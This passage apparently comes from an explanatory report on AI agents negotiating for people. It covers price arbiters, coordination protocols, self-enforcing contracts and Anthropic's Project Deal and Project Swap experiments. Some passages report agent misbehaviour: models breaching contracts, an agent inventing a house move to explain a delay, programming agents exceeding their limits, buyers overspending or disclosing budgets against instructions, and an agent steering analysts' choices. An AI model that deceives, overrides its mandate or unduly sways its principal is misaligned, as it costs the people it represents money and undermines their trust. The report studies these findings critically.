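A delegate can also reveal too much. Suppose the café's delegate mentions that it may pay up to £30. The parcel firm's delegate can now demand £30 and refuse anything lower. The café could reject that price, and the parcel firm would then gain nothing, but a delegate instructed to pay up to £30 will probably accept. The slot changes hands just as it would have at £25, but the café gains nothing because it has paid exactly what the move is worth to it.

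The £10 surplus also has to cover the cost of bargaining. If the talks cost each side £4, the price must fall between £24 and £26 for both to come out ahead. If they cost more than £10 in total, no price can achieve this. A smaller total can still rule out the £25 price when one side bears most of it. For example, a café that uses £6 of its manager's time loses £1 on that deal. Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to sign, so two delegates that have wasted £12 between them may still agree, but their principals would together have been better off leaving the bookings alone. A few messages between language models will usually cost much less than the surplus, but ten minutes of a manager's attention may not.

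### Free conversation or fixed forms

Delegates built on language models can bargain in ordinary conversation, without any of these procedures. This lets them bring up things that nobody planned for. For example, the parcel firm might offer to give up 8 o'clock in return for help with unloading, a trade it couldn't propose on a form with one box for the price. But conversation also makes it harder to tell what a delegate has offered, or whether it has accepted.

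*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared the two approaches. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. Splitting both goods in half would produce 75% of the possible value, while giving each agent all of the good it preferred would produce 100%. Some pairs of agents talked freely, and others had to use set message types for offers and acceptances. In a third version, a program also checked each message before delivering it and sent back any that broke the rules, such as an offer made out of turn.

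Nearly all the free conversations ended in agreement, but the deals captured only 75% to 76% of the possible value, about the same as splitting everything in half. With set message types, every pair agreed. The larger of the two models tested then captured about 84% of the value, while the smaller one barely improved until the checks raised it to 78%. The checks also made both models' results more consistent between runs. These were small Llama models, much weaker than the ones behind today's personal agents, so set message types might help less now.

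In another version of the experiment, three agents had to agree on exactly who would do which of five tasks. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that strict formatting rules and a limit of six rounds were partly to blame. Even so, the result suggests it helps that the best swap at the loading bay needs only two parties to agree.

Delegates also need a way to send these messages. Agents now mostly rely on two standards. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect an agent to tools and data, and Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents could find one another and exchange tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao put their forms inside ordinary A2A messages. They point out that A2A can deliver an offer from the café's delegate to the parcel firm's, but doesn't ensure that the resulting deal will be efficient or leave both sides better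 off.

### Letting code set the price

The delegates can also let an arbiter set the price instead of haggling over it. Cognizant's arbiter, introduced earlier in the hotel example, does this with a one-line calculation. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) gives the example of a holiday package with a list price of $1,050. The buyer has a private ceiling of $1,000 and the seller a private floor of $910. The arbiter takes the lower of the ceiling and the list price, here $1,000, and checks that it is at least the floor. It then sets the price halfway between that amount and the floor, at $955. If the buyer's ceiling had been $900, the arbiter would have reported that no agreement was possible.

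Nash's solution is the halfway point when both sides care only about money. The arbiter would calculate £25 immediately from the café's £30 and the parcel firm's £20, whereas Zeuthen's rule took four concessions.

Language models may search for and discuss hotels, but they don't fill in the limits. Ordinary code submits the seller's bid, and neither side's agents may write the buyer's mandate. Cognizant worries that models trained to be agreeable would otherwise be too kind to each other at their principals' expense. Once the buyer approves the price, the system puts a hold on the money, confirms that the room or package is available, and issues a receipt.

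This arrangement guarantees that the same limits always give the same price, that the buyer never pays more than the stated ceiling, and that neither side's agents see the other's raw figure. It can't guarantee that the figures are honest, as Cognizant acknowledges. A parcel firm that entered £26 instead of £20 would get £28 for its slot. If the café also misstated its limit, entering £24 instead of £30, the arbiter would find no agreement and the £10 surplus would be lost.

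Some mechanisms reward honesty, like the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments described earlier, but a delegate may not respond to the reward as theory predicts. In an auction that Albayaydh and Zhao ran, the item was worth 90 to one bidder, its rivals valued it at 65 and 40, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy was therefore to bid 90. One model did so in all 30 runs. The other did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These mistakes cost nothing because any bid over 65 won at the same price. But if a rival had bid 95, a model that bid 100 would have paid 95 for an item worth 90.

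The arbiter's prices also reveal the limits it is supposed to hide. The café knows that it entered £30, so when the price comes out at £25, it can work out that the parcel firm's floor was £20. Next time it can enter £20 and pay £20. Cognizant's later hotel demonstration restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking, which stops an agent from trying one ceiling after another until it finds the seller's floor. This would help less at the loading bay, where each morning's 8 o'clock slot is a new booking.

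Cognizant calls the arbiter a minimum viable implementation. It considers only price, not delivery times, quality or cancellation terms, and any change in what the buyer wants requires a new deal. Everyone would also depend on whichever company ran it.

### Changing the bookings

After the delegates agree on a price, they still have to change two bookings in a system that other agents may be using at the same time. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *MPAC* that neither MCP nor A2A is designed for this. MCP only connects an agent to its tools. A2A, as they describe it, assumes a single orchestrator that hands out tasks and settles anything unclear, but no one is in charge of both the café and the parcel firm.

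Albayaydh and Zhao instead describe A2A as a protocol whose agents may well represent competing principals. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because A2A can carry messages between rivals' agents but has no rules for what should happen when both rivals want the same slot.

MPAC, the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, is meant to supply those rules. Every delegate first identifies itself to a coordinator, a program that puts all changes into a single order. Under MPAC's stricter settings, a delegate must then announce what it intends to do before doing it. If the café's delegate announces that it wants the 8 o'clock slot, which the parcel firm's delegate has already said it will use, the coordinator sends both a conflict report. Each can accept or dispute the other's claim and give its reasons in plain language. If they can't settle the dispute, they can refer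 it to a person or agent appointed under the session's rules to decide it. If nobody resolves it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the slot, so the parcel firm would keep 8 o'clock.

For dealings between organisations, Qian and colleagues recommend a mode in which nothing changes until the coordinator authorises it. The delegates can submit several changes as one batch that goes through either completely or not at all. Without this, a fault halfway through a swap might leave the café with both slots and the parcel firm with neither. The coordinator also rejects changes based on an outdated version of the bookings. Its log records which principal was behind each change and what information the delegate had at the time, so both businesses can later check who agreed to what.

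In one demonstration, Claude agents representing a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day holiday. The father's agent had claimed the second day for camping, but the mother's agent wanted a small hotel. They agreed on the hotel for that night and camping the next, then entered the whole itinerary at once. In another test, three agents reviewed connected pieces of software in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. But this was a single run, and much of the difference may have come from the agents working in parallel with MPAC and having to take turns without it.

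MPAC can prevent one delegate from silently overwriting another's booking, and it produces a shared record. It doesn't set prices or assess whether they are fair. It assumes that the coordinator is honest, and it only partly protects against delegates that lie. In another demonstration, two agents couldn't agree, and a third Claude agent issued a binding decision. A café that joined on those terms would have given up its right to refuse in the cases where it was most likely to want it, and in those cases it would have been no better off than with a central AI.

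### Contracts that agents write themselves

The delegates can complete tomorrow's swap in one step. A month-long deal is harder. If the café pays £25 each morning to have 8 o'clock every weekday in December, the parcel firm could take the money for a fortnight and then send its vans at 8 anyway.

Current models can't be relied on to keep such promises voluntarily. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks without enforcement. Even when compliance was easy, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of runs against a partner that was keeping to it, depending on the model and the setting. Telling the models not to defect or giving them incentives to comply reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but they earned less. The models often negotiated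 poor contracts when prices and deliveries were very uncertain, and unless told to, they rarely added clauses about what to do if something went wrong.

Alternatively, software could carry out the contract. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project in which Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa got agents to negotiate an agreement and write it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes the terms automatically. So far the project has shown this with two agents at a time. Marro says agents can do in seconds what takes people or companies months or years. For the December arrangement, the café's delegate could deposit the money in the contract, which would release £25 each morning that the parcel firm left the slot free.

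Other experiments support the idea that binding contracts help. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents play games in which each does better by cheating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each agent can propose a contract that attaches payments to particular moves, and the agents vote on which one to adopt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that agents scored an average of 0.801 with contracts and 0.072 with nothing to encourage cooperation, on a scale where universal cheating scores about zero. Agents scored 0.587 when they only played repeatedly, which gave them a chance to punish cheats.

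The form of the contract seems to matter too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a board game in which two players need each other's coloured chips to cross. On boards where neither could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with one that a program enforced. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model decided at each move whether it applied, the figure was 46%, lower than with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few, but players with ordinary-language contracts were more inclined to treat them as sufficient and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

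Automatic enforcement only helps if the terms are right. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) write in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that enforcing an agreement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". Suppose the December contract has access to the bookings but not to what is in the vans. On most mornings the café should have 8 o'clock, but one morning the parcel firm may have an urgent delivery and would lose £100 by waiting. The software has no data that distinguishes that morning from any other, so a fixed rule will be wrong either on ordinary mornings or on urgent ones.

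*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which Marro and La Malfa also co-wrote, turns this into a theorem. When a contract can't distinguish situations that call for different actions, some loss remains that no fine, bonus or restriction can remove. The proof assumes that under any available rule there will be situations in which self-interested parties won't choose the best action. That assumption is already most of the conclusion, so what matters is how often it holds for real contracts. Huang and colleagues think that complete contracts are unrealistic, which is probably true of any contract that runs for a month. But delegates can easily reopen the deal, a remedy the theorem leaves out. The parcel firm could buy back the 8 o'clock slot for the morning of its urgent delivery without proving what was in the van, although a café that noticed the urgency might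 charge nearly £100.

Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, agents that give some weight to everyone's welfare as well as their own. In their simulations of a shared resource, such agents achieved more in total than selfish ones under every type of contract tested. But selfish agents can exploit them, so each side would need some way to verify the other's good intentions. The café would also have to write this concern for others into its delegate's mandate, and accept that the delegate will sometimes give up the café's money because the parcel firm needs the slot more.

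## How well do AI delegates represent real people?

The loading bay delegates had an advantage, because each mandate was based on exact values for the slots. People rarely know what they want that precisely, and they don't tell an agent everything they do know. If a delegate gets their preferences wrong, bargaining skilfully doesn't help much. Suppose the café's delegate valued the move to 8 o'clock at £40 when it was worth only £30 to the café. The delegate could pay £35 for the slot and report a £5 gain when the café had lost £5.

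In two field experiments, both by Anthropic, delegates bargained over people's real belongings. *Project Deal* (2026), the office market in second-hand goods mentioned earlier, mostly showed how well the agents bargained. Its sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), also measured how well the agents knew the people they represented.

### Four copies of one market

For Project Deal in December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees of Anthropic's San Francisco office to prepare the agents that would represent them. Each interview took less than ten minutes and included questions about how the employee wanted the agent to behave. The answers became the agents' instructions. Software then called on the agents in random order, and they couldn't consult the employees they represented, even before committing to a deal. Afterwards, Anthropic paid out each employee's $100 budget as a gift card, adjusted for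 what the agent had bought and sold.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees could watch two of the markets, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one's deals they would carry out. After they had filled in a survey about all four sets of results, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones. That market had more than 500 listings and produced the 186 deals that the employees carried out.

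Participants in the mixed markets were randomly assigned a model, so Anthropic could estimate how much a better agent was worth to the same person or for the same item.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items sold by both models | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
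| Selling price, estimated from all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, estimated from all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so all of these differences are significant except the one in the chance of a sale.

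A few dollars mattered in this market, where the median price was $12 and the average $20.05. Together, the last two estimates imply that the same item would cost $5.13 more when an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than when a Haiku agent sold it to an Opus agent. The number of deals may matter even more. The average employee took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market, so two extra deals is a big difference for someone trying to sell things they no longer want.

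Some individual sales were more lopsided. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The price estimates are less certain than the count of deals. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have gained part of its advantage by finding keener buyers rather than by haggling. This matters little to the ruby's owner, but it matters more when comparing sales to different buyers. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. That gap is about twice what the estimates for the same item would predict, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

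### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

The employees rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06. Employees were more satisfied with Opus's deals by 0.217 points on another seven-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.378). Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the resulting bundles of purchases and sales, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku bundle, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345).

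Anthropic calls the implication uncomfortable because people with weaker agents in a real market might never realise they were losing out. This would be a particular problem if better agents went mainly to people who could pay for them.

The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the scale ran from the buyer at one end to the seller at the other, an overpriced purchase and an underpriced sale would cancel out in the average, even if the same person resented both. The satisfaction ratings avoid this problem but aren't very precise, as they are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.25 points for Opus to an advantage of about 0.7. The survey didn't find a difference in how people felt, but it could have missed a moderate one.

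Still, someone could easily fail to notice a worse deal. A seller whose agent gets $35 for a ruby sees a price within the mandate and no sign that $65 was possible. The employees saw what had happened in all four markets, which ordinary customers wouldn't, and they still didn't reliably prefer the stronger agent's results. An item's price reflects how well an agent bargained for it but not how much its principal wanted it, and some employees may have liked the items in their Haiku bundle better.

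### What agreement on 61% of pairs means

Anthropic tested this in Project Swap. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. There were 201 participants, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French report on Anthropic's experiments. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and arranged swaps on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books by how much each one interested them, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the agents'. Agents and the employees they represented agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs of books.

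After five minutes of conversation, the agents put 61% of book pairs in the same order as their principals did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents matched their principals on about 27 of them. Guessing would match about 22 or 23, so the conversation took the agents just over a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match.

An agent that agrees with its principal on 61% of pairs would identify the principal's favourite of ten books about 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. This estimate uses the Mallows model, a standard statistical description of noisy rankings. Actual errors may not follow that model, so the figure is only a rough guide.

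Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That seems fair, since people probably wouldn't rank ten books the same way twice, so 100% isn't a realistic target, and confusing someone's sixth choice with their seventh does little harm. But 61% is low for trading, because for a typical pair of books, a swap the agent judged an improvement would have left its principal worse off 39% of the time. Agents could do better by swapping only books they ranked far apart.

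The agents traded well. Anthropic attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about the people they represented, and much less to how they traded. It also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Reruns make it easy to compare traders, but if they start from the same chats, they can't measure how much five more minutes of conversation would have helped.

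The value of an agent like this depends on the alternative. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on how people weigh decision quality against the effort they save. Most people could choose a book better than these agents did, but they might not want to approach dozens of colleagues to get it. In Project Deal, 46% of the employees asked said they would pay for such a service.

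### Tough instructions and useful information

Some people in Project Deal asked for an aggressive agent. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude later read all the interviews and identified who had given such instructions, so that Anthropic could compare their results with everyone else's.

The instructions made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.43). Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, which could also easily be chance (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because their owners had named asking prices about $26 higher in the interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

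The agents took some account of the style people asked for. An employee named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one that described wiping away tears and staring into the sunset while it haggled over a bicycle. Its first message also said that it had up to $100 to spend. Everyone had the same $100, so this didn't reveal Rowan's budget, but it did tell sellers that Rowan might spend all of it on a bicycle.

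Project Swap tested instructions more deliberately. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, Clubic reports. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12.

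Clubic concludes that users gain more from choosing a powerful model than from writing careful instructions. This is probably right about instructions to be tough or kind, but other things people tell their agents may still matter. Project Deal's sellers got more when they named higher asking prices, though perhaps partly because their things were worth more. Project Swap's agents did worse than they might have because they lacked information about their principals' tastes. A café would do better to tell its delegate which mornings are busy than to tell it to negotiate hard.

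The 0.12 probably overstates the benefit to readers, because the score was based on Claude's ranking of the books. It measures how well an agent got what it thought its principal wanted. Claude's rankings agreed with the readers' own on only 61% of pairs, so some of Opus's extra success must have gone into getting people books they didn't prefer.

Principals don't always want a better deal. One Project Deal participant told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not be "a haggler", because the other traders were colleagues. If that participant's agent had haggled for another $3 from one of them, it would have represented the participant worse, even though its results in the table would have improved.

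### Speaking for someone in a group

Delegates may also have to represent people in a group that is looking for a shared position rather than buying or selling. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) defined what makes a good representative in that setting and then tried to train one.

They rejected the standard that a representative should say exactly what the person would have said, because differences in wording don't matter if they don't affect the decision. Rowan's agent could drop the cowboy talk and still represent Rowan well if it got the same bicycle at the same price. Matching individual replies can also be misleading, because small differences may build up over several rounds.

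Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare each person's expected benefit when everyone takes part in person with their expected benefit when representatives replace some or all of the participants. Their measure is the largest difference between the two across all the decision procedures being considered, so zero is ideal. The result can depend on which procedures are included. For example, a delegate might represent the café perfectly when an arbiter asks it for a single number, but badly if it accidentally reveals that number in a free conversation.

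Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions on divisive British political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. In each discussion, three to five people wrote down their opinions without seeing one another's. A language model mediator drafted a statement that they might all accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two models to write the criticisms in people's place. They gave each model the question, the person's original opinion and the draft, and sometimes other information about that person. The final tests used 462 people who were not in the training data.

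When representatives trained this way replaced everyone in a group, the revised statement scored about as well as the one based on the people's own criticisms. Models without the training did significantly worse. The trained model with 30 billion parameters also did better than the one with 1 billion. Both are far behind today's models, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate a representative could be now.

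The results also suggest that the outcome can be a poor measure of how well a delegate represents someone. When a model replaced only one person, a separate AI judge found the final statements about equally close to the originals whichever model had written the criticism, even the weakest. Jarrett and colleagues think this was because the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. If so, it might also disregard a person's unusual opinion, even when a delegate represents it accurately. At the loading bay, by contrast, any party to a swap can refuse it, so a single delegate could mistakenly block a good deal or agree to a bad one.

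The study didn't ask participants about the new statements, so a program also estimated how much each person would agree with the final one. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative. They intended their models for trying out decision procedures in simulation and did not recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for a decision. Project Swap, a later test, comes closer to measuring human endorsement because its participants ranked the books themselves, but a taste in novels is much simpler to represent than an opinion on taxation.

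### Unstated, misread and changing preferences

A delegate can be wrong about its principal because the principal never mentioned something, because the delegate misunderstood what the principal said, or because the principal's wishes changed during the talks. These mistakes need different remedies, and a better model won't fix all of them.

In Project Deal, an agent missed an unstated preference when it bought its principal exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but had no information about what he owned, and few people would think to list the things they don't need in a ten-minute interview. A longer interview or access to his shopping history might have caught this, though he might not have wanted to share that history. Asking him one question before the purchase would have been enough, but the rules of the experiment didn't allow it.

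Agents don't necessarily stop when they lack information. While arranging for two employees to share a day out with a dog, one agent in Project Deal explained a delay by inventing a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. Programming agents also tend to carry on. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a study in which three programming agents received 2,208 requests with important details missing. The agents broke at least one of the test's limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, and warnings about possible consequences did little to stop them when it was unclear what they should act on.

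A delegate can misread its principal even when the principal has supplied the right information. One participant in the British discussions supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller of Jarrett and colleagues' trained models left out this main reservation, writing that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The larger model, without special training, made the opposite mistake and questioned whether there should be a tax at all. After training, it supported the tax and included the worry about people leaving.

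Better models should misread less often, and a delegate could read its mandate back to the principal before the talks begin. But Project Swap's 61% doesn't separate what people left out from what the agents misunderstood. Researchers could test this by giving careful human readers the same five-minute chats and asking them to rank the books. If the readers did no better than the agents, the main problem would be what people left out of the chats.

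Neither of Anthropic's experiments could detect preferences that changed during bargaining, because the agents never went back to their principals. People often learn what they want by hearing what they can get. The café might ask for 8 o'clock every day, learn that the parcel firm would willingly give up that slot on Mondays, and realise that Monday is the only morning it needs it. A delegate that kept to its original mandate would keep making concessions to get the slot on the other four days.

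The obvious solution is for the delegate to check back when an offer changes the situation. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms when an agent should return to its user mid-negotiation. But the way a delegate describes an offer can also change what its principal wants. In another Anthropic experiment, 50 professional data analysts worked with Claude on a study for a fictional farming cooperative and made four choices between two reasonable methods. A coin toss decided which method Claude would favour, and Claude wasn't allowed to mislead the analysts. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, they chose the method it favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Even analysts who had already expressed a view changed their minds in 60% of the cases where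 Claude disagreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from Claude.

Anthropic had strengthened Claude's preferences for this experiment, and the choices concerned statistical methods rather than the analysts' own money or tastes. The analysts who used AI also worked faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Even so, a principal's approval is weak evidence that a delegate has represented them well if the delegate persuaded them to give it. It would help if the delegate showed the principal the other side's offer in its original words before adding any advice.

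### Colleagues trading for small sums

Everyone in Project Deal and Project Swap worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that the participants in Project Deal were also technically sophisticated volunteers, and that nobody was trying to cheat them. They presumably knew better than most people how to brief a language model and were more willing to trust one. A café owner might give a much vaguer interview, or refuse to let an agent commit to a deal without asking first.

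The stakes were also low, since someone who failed to sell a bicycle still had it, and an unwanted book was easy to give away. People would probably brief an agent more thoroughly before letting it negotiate a lease, so ten-minute interviews may understate how well a delegate could learn its principal's preferences. But they would also be less forgiving of a mistake like buying a second snowboard, because signing a second lease could ruin a small business.

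Claude also conducted the interviews and played both sides in every negotiation. Models from one family may share habits that help them understand each other. An agent from another company might interpret an offer differently or exploit an opponent that was too eager to agree. These experiments compared only strong and weak versions of Claude, so they can't show how Claude agents would do against agents that run on OpenAI's or Meta's models.

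Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with human brokers and advisers, who have to pass licensing exams, and suggested that agents may also need certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. For the café, the test could be a few questions that the owner and the delegate answer separately before the talks, such as whether to pay £25 for the 8 o'clock slot, or £10 for it on a day when the café opens late. The delegate could then ask the owner about any differences in their answers before making an offer.

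## What decides which side gets the better deal?

Even a delegate that knows exactly what its principal wants can get a poor price. In the loading bay swap, the café's delegate could leave almost all of the £10 surplus to the parcel firm. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a stronger model, a better position, special training or better instructions helps most. Their results differ, partly because they measure success differently.

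### Measures of success

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The share of surplus is how much of the available gain a delegate wins for its own principal. The joint gain is what both sides win together. A breach of mandate occurs when a delegate exceeds the limits its principal set or the powers its principal gave it, for example by paying more than the maximum.

Suppose the café tries out four delegates for ten mornings each. Every morning, the move to 8 o'clock is worth £30 to the café and costs the parcel firm £20.

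| Café's delegate | Deals | Price | Café's total gain | Café's share of surplus | Joint gain | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 10 | £29 | £10 | 10% | £100 | 0 |
| Tough | 6 | £21 | £54 | 54% | £60 | 0 |
| Balanced | 10 | £25 | £50 | 50% | £100 | 0 |
| Careless | 10 | £31 | −£10 | −10% | £100 | 10 |

The tough delegate gets the best result for the café, but the two businesses together do worst with it because four mornings pass without a deal. The careless delegate has a perfect agreement rate and the highest possible joint gain, but the café would have been better off without it. When price is the only issue, joint gain depends only on the number of worthwhile deals made. It is a more useful measure when delegates can also bargain over delivery times or help with unloading, because some deals then produce more joint gain than others.

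### Closing deals is the easy part

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that separates these measures. Each of 13 language models bargained over a price 1,800 times against a program whose limit and urgency were hidden. Another language model put the program's moves into words but couldn't change them. Every model faced the same set of opponents, bought as often as it sold, and opened half of the talks, so no model could score well just by getting an easier position.

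In 600 of the 1,800 negotiations, no price would have suited both sides, and only one model made a deal it should have refused. The models also closed nearly all the worthwhile deals, except for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that Zhang and colleagues included for comparison.

| Negotiator | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of surplus | Negotiations with a serious rule breach |
|---|---|---|---|
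| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 0% |

The simple rule used no language model and gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It closed as many deals as Doubao, so the agreement rate alone can't distinguish a good negotiator from a simple formula. GLM-5.1 missed about one in twenty worthwhile deals but got the best terms of any model on the rest, averaging 72% of the surplus. Its principal would still have to decide whether those terms justified using a delegate that broke the rules about once in every 75 negotiations.

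These gaps amount to a lot of money. In 192 simulated business deals, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best simple rule earned $48,776. However, the opponents' programming made them drift towards their own limits, so a model that won 69% of the surplus against them might not win that share against an equally good delegate.

### When one side has a weaker model

Most real delegates will face another AI, not a fixed program. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bought and sold 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

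When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Replacing the buyer's model with GPT-3.5 cut the discount to 3.0%, while replacing the seller's instead raised it to 17.4%. Zhu and colleagues calculated that, across the three weak models they tried, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so houses must have made up most of these totals. The comparison also covers only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. Sellers were probably hurt more than these percentages suggest, because a 14% fall in the sale price can eliminate most of the profit.

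The weaker models also broke their mandates. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Even o3, the best bargainer in the test, exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases. When the budget was below the seller's cost, the buyer should have walked away, but some buyers kept asking for a lower price until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

Generous budgets caused different problems. Sellers often asked buyers how much they could spend, and many buyers told them, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Some then agreed to pay more than the list price. Buyers with the largest budgets also got discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't buy without a discount. But many buyers with money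 to spare accepted the first price they could afford. So it would make sense for the café to give its delegate a target of perhaps £23 as well as a limit of £30.

o3 illustrates how the measures can conflict. It won the biggest discounts as a buyer and conceded least as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller because it combined good prices with a good number of sales.

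All nine models are now out of date. Breaches of mandate seem to have become rarer, as seven of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench committed no serious ones. The gap between strong and weak bargainers has persisted. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models, some of them newer, against one another. In a sale where the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both seller and buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sold well but bought badly. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly at both, although it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks, so such scores may be a poor guide to choosing a delegate.

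### Opening offers and the seller's advantage

Ríos and colleagues also looked at whether selling is easier than buying. They had each model bargain against a copy of itself and widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value from 10 to 90. Sellers got the larger share when the gap was small, but the advantage shifted to buyers at a gap of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

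The seller always spoke first in these games, so the advantage may have come from making the opening offer rather than from selling. The switch to the buyer's side could have happened because sellers opened too low. In a related experiment, sellers whose costs ranged from 20 to 40 often opened at 50 or another round number. A seller who opens at 50 can't win much of the surplus from a buyer who would have paid 80.

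That experiment was meant to test anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. Ríos and colleagues expressed each opening offer and final price as a position between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The two positions were strongly correlated, at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always came with a higher final price. The researchers concluded that better reasoning hadn't eliminated anchoring in the models.

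This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the opening offer and the final price are both measured by how far they lie between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The two measures can rise together even if the opening offer has no effect on the price. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45. With a cost of 40 and a value of 60, the opening offer is 50% of the way from cost to value, and the final price is 25% of the way. With a cost of 20 and the same value, the figures are 75% and 62.5%. Anchoring may well be real, but a better test would choose the opening offers at random and see whether final prices followed.

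### Warmth, toughness and preparation

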